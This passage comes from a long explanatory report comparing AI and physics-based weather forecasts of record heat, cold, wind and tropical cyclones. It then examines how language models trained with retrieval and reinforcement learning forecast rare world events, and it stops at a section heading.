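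A parallel study, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), compared HRES with operational GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a newer AI model, Aurora, on records from 2022. All four started from the same analysis, which was also the reference. HRES had the smallest errors on observed cold and wind records, but Aurora beat it on heat records at every lead time. After recalibration, Aurora and GraphCast generally came first, though HRES remained best for cold and wind at short lead times.

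Biegert and colleagues report that the differences in ranking in the 2022 study came mainly from miscalibration, or systematic errors in the forecast values, rather than from failure to tell dangerous days from safe ones. The AI models mostly missed records, while HRES mostly raised false alarms. Recalibration removed the effect of damping, so HRES's remaining advantage on cold and wind in the first days is harder to dismiss. It could reflect HRES's finer grid, errors it shares with the reference, or real difficulty for AI models in unfamiliar conditions.

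### What the records can say about training data

Zhang and colleagues compared AI models with HRES, which solves physical equations, runs on a finer grid and wasn't trained to minimise squared error. Any of these differences could explain an AI model's deficit on records. Unlike the experiment that removed strong storms from FourCastNet's training data, their study didn't vary the training data alone.

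It's also unclear how much of this weather was missing from the training data. Zhang and colleagues call it out of distribution because at least one variable went beyond its past range for that place and calendar month. But these records are specific to a place and month, so GraphCast may have learned from similar weather in other places, as it seems to have done for Dubai's rain, or in other months. A temperature that breaks a record in Siberia in May may be common there in July. Van Velthoven and colleagues add that the atmosphere can be in an unfamiliar state without breaking any local record.

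Some of the records may have been in the training data. The version of GraphCast that produced the 2020 forecasts had trained on data through 2019, but Zhang and colleagues defined records by the period to 2017. They also describe operational GraphCast as fine-tuned on analyses from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year. If that description applies to the forecasts they used, the model had been trained on the records it was tested on and still did worse than HRES. The fine-tuning may have been too brief for the model to learn much from a few rare days, but missing data would still be an odd explanation for errors on events that were in the training data.

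Smoothing also seems to reduce the number of records that some models forecast. FuXi forecast 1,096 wind records two days ahead but only 38 ten days ahead, and its cold records fell from 694 to 19. HRES's wind records rose slightly, from 4,438 to 4,681. As with its forecasts of Dubai's rain, FuXi's training years were the same at both lead times, so averaging explains the drop better than a gap in the data.

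Pangu-Weather didn't follow that pattern. It forecast 1,344 wind records two days ahead and 1,452 ten days ahead. Its developers trained it to forecast up to 24 hours ahead, and it chains these shorter forecasts to reach day ten, so its day-ten forecast isn't necessarily the average of the possible outcomes. It still had larger errors than HRES on observed wind records at ten days. Averaging over ten days of uncertainty therefore can't be the full explanation for every AI model.

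Zhang and colleagues also found that the AI models tended to make errors on the same events, and suggest that shared training data may be responsible. A common gap in the data would produce this pattern, but so would models that all output an average, because they would all miss the records that were hardest to predict from the starting conditions.

Whatever its cause, the deficit matters to anyone who issues warnings straight from a single AI forecast. They would miss many records, and corrections based on past cases would become less reliable the further the weather went beyond those cases. But the comparison is weak evidence about missing training data, because damping, selection by outcome and the choice of reference can produce much of the pattern without any gap in the data. The errors on wind, and HRES's advantage on cold and wind in the first days, are consistent with a real problem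 with extrapolation but don't show that there is one.

Zhang and colleagues expect AI models that forecast a whole distribution to have similar difficulty with records, because these models train on the same historical data. Such models don't have to report an average, so their performance on records is a better test of whether the training data cause the difficulty.

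## Probabilistic AI forecasts beyond the historical record

Some members of an ensemble can exceed the record even when the ensemble mean is well below it. Suppose the temperatures possible on a given day follow a normal distribution with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and the local record is 40°C. The chance of breaking the record is 16%, so about eight members of a well-calibrated 50-member ensemble would exceed 40°C. Over 100 such days, the temperature would exceed 40°C on about 16. A network that predicts the conditional mean would forecast 38°C every day and miss all of them.

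Zhang and colleagues expected AI ensembles to struggle with extremes, and three studies from October 2026 tested whether they do. Two cover record-breaking weather, and the third covers tropical cyclones.

### How a network produces an ensemble

Some developers train a network directly on the CRPS. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, describe one such model, FGN, which Google runs operationally as WeatherNext 2. During training, FGN makes two forecasts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, of each outcome $y$. The penalty is

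$$\frac{|x_1-y|+|x_2-y|}{2}-\frac{|x_1-x_2|}{2}$$

The first term favours forecasts close to the outcome, and the second favours forecasts that differ from each other. For the storm that brings either no rain or 100 mm with equal chance, a network that forecasts 50 mm both times gets a penalty of 50. A network that picks 0 or 100 mm at random for each forecast gets a penalty of 0 if at least one forecast is right and 100 if both are wrong. Both are wrong a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is 25. Training therefore pushes the network to forecast the real range of outcomes instead of their average.

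FGN's forecasts vary for two reasons. FGN represents aleatoric uncertainty by drawing 32 random numbers at every six-hour step, which slightly alter how the whole network processes the weather. Alet and colleagues attribute epistemic uncertainty to finite training data and imperfect learning. To represent it, they train four networks from different starting values and take a quarter of the ensemble from each. As in any deep ensemble, all four networks can still make the same mistake.

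*GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) used a different method called diffusion. During training, the network learns to remove noise added to real weather data. To make a forecast, it starts from pure noise and refines it in repeated passes, guided by the two most recent states of the atmosphere, until it has a plausible change for the next 12 hours. Thirty of these 12-hour steps make a 15-day forecast, and starting again with new noise produces another member of the ensemble. In forecasts of Typhoon Hagibis, which struck Japan in October 2019, individual members kept their fine detail even 15 days ahead, but the average of 50 members was blurred, much like GraphCast's forecast.

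Both methods remove the incentive to smooth, but neither adds any extreme weather to the training data.

### Record heat in 2022

Wessel and colleagues compared WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They scored temperature forecasts made 12 to 120 hours ahead for land points worldwide throughout 2022. They counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the ERA5 maximum from 1979 to 2017 for the same place, month and hour of day, so an unusually warm night could also count. They fixed these thresholds in advance and scored every case, which avoids the forecaster's dilemma.

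They also tested a statistically corrected version of ECMWF's ensemble, since weather services usually correct the raw output before using it. For each place and lead time, they used forecasts from 2018 and 2019 to adjust the ensemble's average and spread, and replaced its members with draws from a normal distribution.

| Forecast | Reduction in Brier penalty for records, 72 hours ahead | Occurrence ratio for records, 72 hours ahead | Records above every member, 12 to 120 hours ahead |
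|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble | – | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| Corrected ECMWF ensemble | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| Operational GenCast | 21% | 0.94–0.96 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |

ECMWF's ensemble forecast too few records, with an occurrence ratio well above 1. This is consistent with a known weakness of physics-based ensembles, whose members are too similar near the ground. The two AI models forecast about the right number. Their probabilities for how far a record would be exceeded were also reliable, as shown by the severity check for tail calibration.

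The last column needs more care because it covers only cases in which a record occurred. Even an ideal ensemble would miss some records entirely. On days when the true chance of a record is 1%, for example, 50 members drawn from the true distribution all stay below the record 60% of the time. An ensemble that overstates the chance of records will miss fewer. The corrected ECMWF ensemble missed about as few as WeatherNext 2, but its probabilities implied 39% more records than occurred, whereas WeatherNext 2 did not overstate the chance of records.

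A simple correction based on two years of forecasts reduced the raw ensemble's Brier penalty by 14%, so more than half of WeatherNext 2's 24% advantage over the raw ensemble could come from avoiding its routine errors. WeatherNext 2 still had a clear advantage over the corrected ensemble, with a penalty about 12% lower. That figure is closer than the 24% to what a weather service would gain by switching.

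As with single-value forecasts, the result depends on which weather dataset is treated as the truth. The figures in the table use ECMWF's operational analysis, which both AI models had trained on. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 instead, ECMWF's ensemble had a better Brier score for record-breaking events than either AI model at 72 hours, though the AI models did better at 84 hours. The operational analysis and ERA5 contained 795,818 and 622,799 such events respectively, but shared only 317,268. Much of the AI models' disadvantage when scored against ERA5 came from events that were records only in the operational analysis. The models had given these events a high probability, so forecasts that counted as successes under the operational analysis became false alarms under ERA5.

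Weather stations offer a more independent check, although both references also draw on their measurements. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2's Brier penalty for records was 10% lower than the raw ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% lower at 84 hours. About half of the station records were above every member of the AI ensembles, while 62–63% were above every member of ECMWF's. All the models missed many more records at the stations, probably because a station measures the temperature at one spot, whereas a forecast covers a whole grid cell. The station results support the AI models' advantage, but suggest that it was smaller at 72 hours than the headline figure.

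These differences were visible in the July 2022 heatwave. Every member of ECMWF's ensemble forecast too low a temperature for London on 19 July, both 36 and 12 hours ahead, while both AI models assigned substantial probability to temperatures near the observed value. For Brussels, however, the AI models at first forecast temperatures that were too high and corrected this only as the day approached.

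The records in this study were not necessarily new to the models. A record was a temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for its location, but both AI models had trained on data through 2021, which could include temperatures above that maximum at the same place from 2018 to 2021. Alet and colleagues had also used 2022 to evaluate FGN during development. The networks that produced the forecasts had not trained on 2022, but using that year to choose the design may have given WeatherNext 2 a small advantage in it.

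### Thresholds beyond the record

In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven and colleagues extended the baseline to 2021, so it covered every year used to train any of their models. They compared ECMWF's ensemble with WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, a lightweight version of GenCast trained only on data through 2018. The forecasts, made two to ten days ahead, covered heat, cold and wind over land in 2022 on a coarser grid of 1.5 degrees.

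Someone who breaks a record by a tenth of a degree has hardly left the range of past experience, and the same is true of a forecast. The researchers therefore raised the threshold in steps. If $r$ is the old record for a place and month, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that month's highest value from year to year, the threshold is

$$u=r+ks$$

For a place where the July record is 38°C and the hottest July temperature varies by 1.5°C from year to year, setting $k$ to 2 gives a threshold of 41°C. For cold, they subtracted $ks$ from the record low. They scored each forecast with the threshold-weighted CRPS, using ERA5 as the main reference. Two days ahead, the AI models reduced the penalty of ECMWF's ensemble by the following amounts:

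| Extreme | At the old record ($k=0$) | Two standard deviations beyond ($k=2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, all four models | 18 to 34% | 55 to 62% |
| Cold, all four models | 34 to 41% | 20 to 42% |
| Wind, GenCast-mini | 29% worse | 37% worse |
| Wind, other three models | 16 to 19% | Still better |

The heat advantage grew as the threshold rose, whereas a cap near the old record would seem to make it shrink. The advantage fell with lead time. Ten days ahead, it was 2 to 10% at the old record but still 26 to 46% at the highest threshold.

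The results for wind were weaker. For winds two standard deviations beyond the record, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were both about 5% worse than ECMWF's ensemble ten days ahead. WeatherNext 2's probabilities implied more than five times as many of these extreme winds as occurred. Only ArchesWeatherGen outperformed ECMWF's ensemble at every threshold and lead time, but it was about 20% worse on ordinary wind forecasts two days ahead, so a model's average score can overstate or understate its performance on records.

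The choice of reference affected these results too. When scored against ECMWF's operational analysis, the three AI models trained only on ERA5 were generally worse than ECMWF's ensemble when the threshold was the old heat record. Their results improved as the threshold rose, and in most cases they outperformed the ensemble.

### Gains on days without a record

A threshold-weighted score includes every day, so a forecaster can improve it by giving more probability to records that are broken or less to records that aren't. Van Velthoven and colleagues separated these two sources of improvement. For heat forecasts two days ahead, with the threshold at the old record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain came from cases in which no record was broken. For the other three models, the share was between 54 and 58%.

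Avoiding false alarms is a valuable skill because they do harm, but it differs from the skill of forecasting an unprecedented heatwave that is about to happen. This distinction matters more at higher thresholds. ERA5 contained 5,129 cases above the old heat record, each a grid point at a particular time, but only 28 that were two standard deviations beyond it. The expected number of these from ECMWF's ensemble was about 8.3 times as high.

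Such a comparison cannot rule out a cap. Suppose an ensemble gives a 50% chance of passing a threshold on 466 occasions, and the temperature passes it on 28 of them. The forecasts imply 233 exceedances, 8.3 times the actual number, and their Brier penalties add up to 466 × 0.25 = 116.5. A model that can never forecast anything above the threshold gets a penalty of 1 for each of the 28 exceedances and 0 on the other occasions, for a total of 28. Its score is 76% better, even though it misses every exceedance.

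The four AI models' probabilities implied between 0.6 and 2.5 times as many of these extremes as occurred, so the models did not have a hard cap. It is harder to tell whether they gave those probabilities on the right days. On the 28 exceedances alone, WeatherNext 2's CRPS was 18% higher than that of ECMWF's ensemble, and GenCast-mini's was 20% higher. But a comparison on only those cases favours an ensemble that forecasts too many extremes, so it is no more conclusive than the overall score.

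In the study by Wessel and colleagues, ECMWF's ensemble had the opposite fault and predicted too few heat records. The studies used different grids, references and baselines, and the excess that Van Velthoven and colleagues report is for temperatures much further beyond the record. They suggest that part of the AI models' growing advantage may come from differences in climate between ERA5 and ECMWF's newer model. If hot-day temperatures at some place have a year-to-year standard deviation of only half a degree, a model that runs one degree warmer than ERA5 there will make an ordinary record look two standard deviations more extreme. An AI model trained on ERA5 doesn't have this offset, whether or not it can extrapolate.

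The results for cold are better evidence that AI models can forecast deep records when they happen. ERA5 contained 203 cases that were at least two standard deviations beyond the old cold record. Two days ahead, all four AI models had smaller tail penalties on these cases than ECMWF's ensemble. WeatherNext 2's average penalty was 0.38°C, compared with the ensemble's 0.74°C. Its penalty on all other days was only slightly higher, so exaggeration cannot explain the improvement. GenCast-mini had seen no data after 2018, and about 86% of its gain came from the extremes that occurred. However, the 203 cases may come from a few cold spells, since that year's cold records on land were concentrated in South America.

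### Where cyclones go and how strong they become

Tropical cyclones are a harder test than heat because the strongest winds occupy a small area and can change quickly. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues evaluated forecasts of 178 cyclones whose sustained winds reached at least 64 knots, or hurricane strength. They ran GenCast and NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3, both trained only on ERA5, for 125 storms from 2021 to 2023. For the other 53, from 2025, they used archived forecasts from FGN and operational GenCast. Each forecast started 12 hours before the first reported wind observation and ran for 15 days.

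To score forecasts of a storm's position, the researchers turned the positions forecast by the ensemble's members into a smooth map of probability density. The score is the negative logarithm of the density at the storm's actual position, so lower is better. This score gives an ensemble credit for showing two separate paths when the storm might take either, unlike the distance to the average forecast position.

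| Storms scored | Model | Share of storms on which it beat ECMWF's ensemble | Average score | ECMWF's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 106 from 2021–2023 | GenCast | 68% | 13.31 | 13.49 |
| 106 from 2021–2023 | FourCastNet 3 | 58% | 13.39 | 13.49 |
| 41 from 2025 | FGN | About 90% | 12.13 | 13.06 |
| 41 from 2025 | Operational GenCast | 78% | 12.55 | 13.06 |

FGN's lead of 0.93 means that it typically assigned the storm's true position about 2.5 times the probability density that ECMWF's ensemble did. GenCast's lead in the earlier period corresponds to a factor of 1.2. The difference between the two leads does not measure how much AI models improved, because the storms differed and ECMWF upgraded its ensemble several times.

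The AI models did less well on cyclone strength. In 2025, FGN and operational GenCast both forecast peak winds that were too weak at short and intermediate lead times, while the average error of ECMWF's ensemble stayed below 10%. The AI ensembles also had too little spread in their wind forecasts, and the actual wind was too often stronger than every member had forecast. In the earlier period, GenCast underestimated peak winds by more than FourCastNet 3 did, even though its average score around cyclones was better, with a CRPS 3 to 5% lower at most lead times.

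The training data are a plausible source of the weak winds. Tropical cyclones are too weak in ERA5, and the AI models' distributions of wind and pressure stayed close to ERA5's even after further training on ECMWF's operational analyses, which have stronger cyclones. If the data are the source, the problem would be more that the example storms are too weak than that they are missing. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that the resemblance does not prove the cause, and they did not test it by retraining a model on corrected storms.

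In the forecast storms, lower pressure still went with stronger wind almost as consistently as in the operational analysis. The rank correlations were −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the analysis. A rank correlation measures only how consistently stronger storms have lower pressures. It would be the same if every wind speed were 20% too low, so it does not show that a model has learned the physical law connecting pressure and wind.

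These results are consistent with FourCastNet's failure after Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from its training data. That network also forecast tracks well. The models in the new study had trained on decades that included violent cyclones, and the evaluation covered every category of hurricane. Accurate track forecasts are therefore little evidence of whether a model could forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data.

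The evaluation also included only storms that became hurricanes, so it did not penalize a model for forecasting cyclones that never formed. The position score left out 12 of the 53 storms in 2025 because too few members of at least one ensemble produced a matching track. In another benchmark, TCBench, an American physics-based ensemble outperformed the tested AI ensembles on track forecasts. TCBench used different models, seasons and scores, so FGN's 90% should not be taken as representative of AI models in general.

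### Records that are new only locally

The United Kingdom first reached 40°C in July 2022, but southern Spain often reaches it in summer. A network trained on the whole globe therefore had many training examples of air that hot. To forecast London's record, it had to predict that such air would arrive there, and it could have learned much of this from earlier, milder heatwaves in Europe. The removal experiment, in which learning about storms transferred between ocean basins, shows that examples from elsewhere can make a large difference.

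None of the three studies measured how unusual an event was compared with everything in a model's training data. In the two studies of records, each threshold is specific to one place and month, so a higher threshold selects events that are more extreme for that place but not necessarily new to the network. A temperature two standard deviations beyond a local record may be common a few hundred kilometres away.

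There were far fewer independent extremes than records. The hundreds of thousands of heat records in 2022 came from a limited number of heatwaves, including those in India and Pakistan in March and in western Europe in July. Wessel and colleagues report a 90% interval of 23 to 26% for WeatherNext 2's Brier gain, but they calculated it by resampling five-day blocks from 2022, so it does not include variation between years. That year was also the third in a row with La Niña, a cooling of the equatorial Pacific, and few heat records occurred near the equator.

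A small sample can refute a general claim more easily than it can measure an advantage. In 2022, AI ensembles gave records about the right total probability and beat ECMWF's ensemble on the deep cold records that occurred, which they could not have done if AI models were unable to forecast past a local record. The expectation that probabilistic models would share the deficit that Zhang and colleagues found is therefore wrong for temperature, at least compared with that year's ECMWF ensemble. The question remains partly open for wind.

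These models may still fail to forecast an event with no counterpart in their training data, and Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule this out. Sun and colleagues removed strong tropical storms from their training data. A proper score would reward a network trained on that data for giving such storms no probability. An ensemble of 50 or 1,000 members would then miss them as completely as a single forecast, unless the network had learned something from milder storms that let it predict stronger ones.

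## Language models that forecast world events

Startups and researchers now use large language models, the kind of system behind AI chatbots, to forecast elections, conflicts and markets. A weather network can learn about violent storms only from the weather in its training set, but a language model trains on text, which includes histories of wars, studies of bank failures and reports on levee breaches. An event can be missing from the cases used to score a language model and still appear in the text it trained on.

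### Training a forecaster on the news

A language model is first trained to predict text one piece at a time. It can then answer a question such as "Will the government fall by June?" with a probability. Developers improve these forecasts by searching for recent news and adding it to the question, which is called retrieval, and sometimes by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a question whose outcome the developers already know, and they adjust its parameters to make the better attempts more likely. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, for example, describes a 2025 experiment in which the reward for a 14-billion-parameter model was minus the Brier penalty.

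In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on questions that other language models wrote from the news. They started with about 248,000 articles from June 2023 to April 2025. For each article, one model wrote up to three questions with short answers. One sample question is who will become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. A second model discarded questions that the article didn't clearly answer and kept the best of the rest. Over 40% of the questions it kept contained their own answers, so it rewrote or rejected them. After further filtering, 52,183 of about 745,000 questions remained.

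During training, the model receives up to five passages of news from at least a month before the question resolves. It gives an answer and a probability $q$ that the answer is right. The reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}1+2q-q^2 & \text{if the answer is right}\\ -q^2 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

If a model states probability $q$ for an answer whose true chance of being right is $p$, its expected reward is $p+2pq-q^2$. This is highest at $q=p$, so the model does best by stating the true chance. Without the added 1 for a right answer, the highest expected reward would be only $p^2$, or 0.0025 for an answer with a 5% chance. A model that Chandak and colleagues trained without the added 1 answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. With the 1 included, which raises the highest expected reward for the 5% answer to 0.0525, the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

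On 302 questions from May to August 2025, the trained model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, which has about 15 times as many parameters. However, some larger models gave the right answer more often. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that this kind of training has not been tested in expert tournaments or with real money.

The reward does little to improve the model's estimates of unlikely outcomes. It depends only on the answer the model gives, so it would be the same whether the model gave its second choice a 9% or a one-in-a-million chance. If none of the model's attempts names the surprising outcome that occurred, training can lower its confidence in the wrong answers but cannot reinforce the right one. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists the scarcity of similar events among the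 main difficulties of training these forecasters.

### Which events become questions

To score a forecast, someone has to think of the event in advance, define it precisely and learn the outcome soon enough for the score to be useful. These requirements exclude many of the most important events. Chandak and colleagues also removed all of the roughly 88,000 questions with numerical answers, so they could keep a question about whether a war will start but not one about how many people it will kill.

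Questions written after an event can also reveal what was surprising about it. Chandak and colleagues give "Which company will the US Government buy a >5% stake in by September 2025?" as an example of an open-ended question. A forecaster who reads it no longer has to predict that the government would buy such a stake, only which company it would choose.

The best-known benchmark, ForecastBench (2025), uses questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Every two weeks its developers sample 1,000 questions, of which 500 are single questions and 500 are pairs. Half are market questions from four forecasting platforms, and half are dataset questions that a program generates from five regularly updated sources, with data such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that only a fraction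 of the questions have resolved, and that these are mostly short-term and from datasets.

Some market questions concern disasters. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, one of the four platforms, asked whether the jihadist group JNIM would take control of Mali's capital, Bamako, by 1 June 2026. The answer was "no", as it is for most such questions, because catastrophes are rare. A single "no" provides little evidence of whether a 2% forecast was better than a 10% forecast.

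### Accuracy compared with skilled people

Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that their average Brier penalty on ForecastBench was 0.081, compared with 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model at the time. It projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026.

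Language models had probably matched superforecasters' accuracy by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, searches for news and combines forecasts from several models. A test of whether it was as accurate as superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't establish it. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison also depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

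On market questions, forecasters receive the current market price along with the question, so a good score may owe much to the judgement of the people who set the price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined 527 forecasters on ForecastBench as of 11 August. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than the price they had received, and none beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

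AI systems have also done well in tournaments, taking first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026 (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). But Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares recent tournaments to exhibition matches. In separate head-to-head comparisons, professional forecasters beat the bots in each of the four quarters up to mid-2025, and *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the professionals still led individual bots. On balance, the best AI systems seem to be about as accurate as the best people on the questions found on forecasting platforms.

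This doesn't show that they are equally good at forecasting catastrophes. The original human comparison in *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used 200 questions. If all 200 had been about separate disasters, each with a 1% chance, a forecaster who gave each one 0.1% would worsen their expected Brier score by 0.00008 per question, about 1/250 of the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters.

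### Results on unlikely and surprising outcomes

No published evaluation seems to report separately how well language models forecast rare or surprising world events. The closest results group questions by other features, such as market price. *TimeSeek* (2026) compared models with prediction markets and found them most competitive when the market price was near 50%, and least competitive when it was near 0 or 100%. This gives reason to doubt that the models match markets on unlikely events, but it doesn't isolate the cases where an event happened after the market had almost ruled it out.

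Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and sorted the results by topic and trading volume. The models did worse on heavily traded questions than on lightly traded ones, but only for events after the training cutoff. Li and colleagues conclude that prominent events are easy to predict when a model could have memorised them and hard when they are new. However, prominent events are not necessarily improbable. On the post-cutoff questions, a constant forecast at the observed frequency had a Brier penalty of 0.216, which implies that the less common answer occurred about 32% of the time.

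Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, examined the tails of forecasts directly, but for numbers rather than political events. They asked up to 30 language models to predict how a series of numbers would continue by giving five quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. They scored the forecasts with the CRPS and checked whether models with higher scores on general benchmarks forecast better. A positive rank correlation in the table means that they did.

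| Series | Rank correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Measles cases, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| Measles cases, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| Simulated epidemic, up to 210 steps ahead | −0.62 |
| Linear growth with a similar break | +0.61 |
| American house prices from the end of 2005, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |

The more capable models detected accelerating growth and extended it further. Their 90th percentiles rose with the trend, while their 10th percentiles hardly changed. When growth stopped, the high upper tail greatly worsened their scores.

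Merrill and colleagues chose the house-price series because a break had occurred, so it cannot show how often such failures happen. The measles result is better evidence because it covers 1,339 outbreaks by state and season from 1928 to 1962, without selecting the severe ones. The higher 90th percentiles for measles were closer to the actual peaks in severe seasons but far too high in the more common mild ones. The fault was therefore overconfidence that a trend would continue, rather than a failure to predict extremes. The study's quantiles stopped at the 90th percentile, so it provides no evidence about one-in-1,000 events.

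A benchmark of yes-or-no questions can miss errors in the tail of a forecast distribution. In a simulated strategy game, more capable models had better Brier scores on yes-or-no questions (+0.45) but worse CRPS on matching numerical questions at the longest horizon (−0.42). Calculating both scores from the same forecasts produced the same reversal.

### Facts seen once and events that have not happened

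Missing data affects language models in a second way, by leading them to make false statements. Kalai and Vempala proved a lower limit on how often this happens in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They call a model calibrated if, among statements it produces with a given probability, the average frequency of those statements in real text equals that probability. Under their main assumptions, with 99% probability over the training data,

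$$\text{false statements}\ \ge\ M-\text{miscalibration}-300\,\frac{\text{number of true facts}}{\text{number of falsehoods}}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n}$$

where $n$ is the number of training documents and $M$ is the Good–Turing estimate, the number of facts that appear exactly once in them divided by $n$.

Suppose a million posts each describe what someone ate for lunch, where and why, and half of them contain a fact that appears in no other post. About half of future posts will then describe lunches missing from the training data, so a calibrated model has to give about half its probability to unseen lunches. The model can't distinguish the real unseen lunches from the false ones, so if there are a billion false lunches for each real one, nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. The formula then gives a falsehood rate of at least 49%.

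The theorem applies to arbitrary facts such as birthdays, but not to systematic ones such as sums. Kalai and Vempala assume that the world doesn't change, that the documents are independent and contain no errors, and that each contains at most one such fact. They also assume that false statements far outnumber true ones and that all unseen statements look about equally likely after training. The last assumption can be relaxed, but *Innovation* (2026) points out that one weaker version of the bound becomes vacuous when the training set is large enough. For facts that appear many times, such as the titles of well-known articles, the theorem gives no reason to expect errors. Developers can reduce false statements with further training, but this makes the model somewhat less calibrated.

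When a language model estimates the chance of a coup in some country next year, it can make an error about a fact missing from its training data or about the probability itself. If it gives the date of the last coup as 2019 when it was 2011, anyone can look up the right date, and retrieval may correct the mistake. If it gives a 2% chance when the true chance is 8%, no document contains the correct answer. A forecast of 8% isn't false if no coup happens, and the forecaster should aim for calibration. The factual error can contribute to the error in probability, since an invented coup would distort an estimate based on history. But the theorem assumes an unchanging world, so it doesn't imply a lower limit on errors about the future.

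### Whether text can replace missing cases

The engineer who measured seepage below 5 m could not learn from her readings that the levee would overflow. A language model given the same readings and the levee's height could apply knowledge of overflowing levees from engineering texts. Text can also supply cases from distant places and centuries, and theories of why banks fail or epidemics end. *Tetlock Among the Machines* argues that the main advantage of AI forecasters is that they can base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies and detailed analysis. For one question, an AI system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

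Merrill and colleagues tested whether such knowledge improves forecasts. Early case counts in an epidemic may fit continued growth about as well as growth that is about to stop, but medical texts explain why outbreaks end. When the researchers told the models only that the measles series described a communicable disease, the correlation at 20 weeks rose from −0.50 to −0.08. The prompt didn't identify the disease, place or year, so this result supports the case for optimism. Naming the country and start date of COVID-19 outbreaks helped even more, but the models may have memorized what happened there.

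For hyperinflation, naming the series made no difference, although models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 trials when asked directly. In its forecast of Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise them, but it still followed the trend and gave medians about seven million times too high. Its training data included the relevant history, but that history didn't affect the forecast enough.

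Training text alone also helped only modestly on the ordinary questions that Li and colleagues used. Without any news, four Claude models had penalties 11 to 15% lower than that of the constant forecast. Three of them had training cutoffs after the test period began, so their training data may have included some of the outcomes. The fourth, Opus 4.1, had the best score.

Historical frequencies taken from text may also be biased. A weather record can lack disasters because it is short, whereas newspapers cover coups much more fully than uneventful years. History is also a poor guide when something unprecedented is happening. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, including by giving AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, in 2026. In the forecasters'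 defence, it notes that these misses are correlated and might amount to one large mistake instead of many.

The most direct test would adapt the experiment in which Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed strong storms from a weather network's training data. Researchers could train one language model on text that includes economic theory but no accounts of bank runs, and train a control model with the same number of other documents removed instead. If both models gave similar and accurate probabilities of runs on later banks, theory and analogy would have made up for the missing cases. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* suggests a related test, removing all knowledge of modern events from a model and then having it forecast them. The evaluators would need to include years and countries where no such events happened, or models that exaggerate the risk would score too well.

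For models already in use, evaluators could collect events to which a model gave about a 1% chance and count how many occurred. If the forecasts are reliable, about 100 of 10,000 independent events should occur, give or take 20. If the model had instead given each event a 1 in 10,000 chance, only about one should occur, which is too few to be informative. In practice, the events may also not be independent, since a single war could decide dozens of them.

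The Forecasting Research Institute plans to add quantile questions to ForecastBench in autumn 2026, which would make tail forecasts easier to examine. The institute also uses Freeciv, the strategy game in the study by Merrill and colleagues. Researchers can estimate the true probability of a rare event, such as an empire's collapse, by replaying a saved game thousands of times and counting how often it happens. They can then compare that estimate with a model's forecast. But Freeciv has fixed, published rules, so success there would be weaker evidence that a model can forecast wars and financial crises.

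## Supplying the missing events or assumptions

Weather researchers can run a physics-based model many times from a saved state to produce rare events that a single run would probably lack. Training a network on these events offers a way to test whether missing data causes its failures. If it does, a network that has never trained on strong storms should forecast them better after training on simulated ones. FourCastNet's forecasts of strong storms improved when its training data included strong storms from another ocean. Those storms came from the same reanalysis as the rest of its data, whereas simulated storms also introduce the errors of the model that produced them.

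When nobody can simulate the missing events, an analyst can add an assumption about how a distribution's tail falls off or how a curve continues beyond the data. Better forecasts would support both the diagnosis and the assumption, but worse ones would be harder to interpret because the assumption can be wrong even if the diagnosis is right.

### Turning ordinary hurricanes into extreme ones

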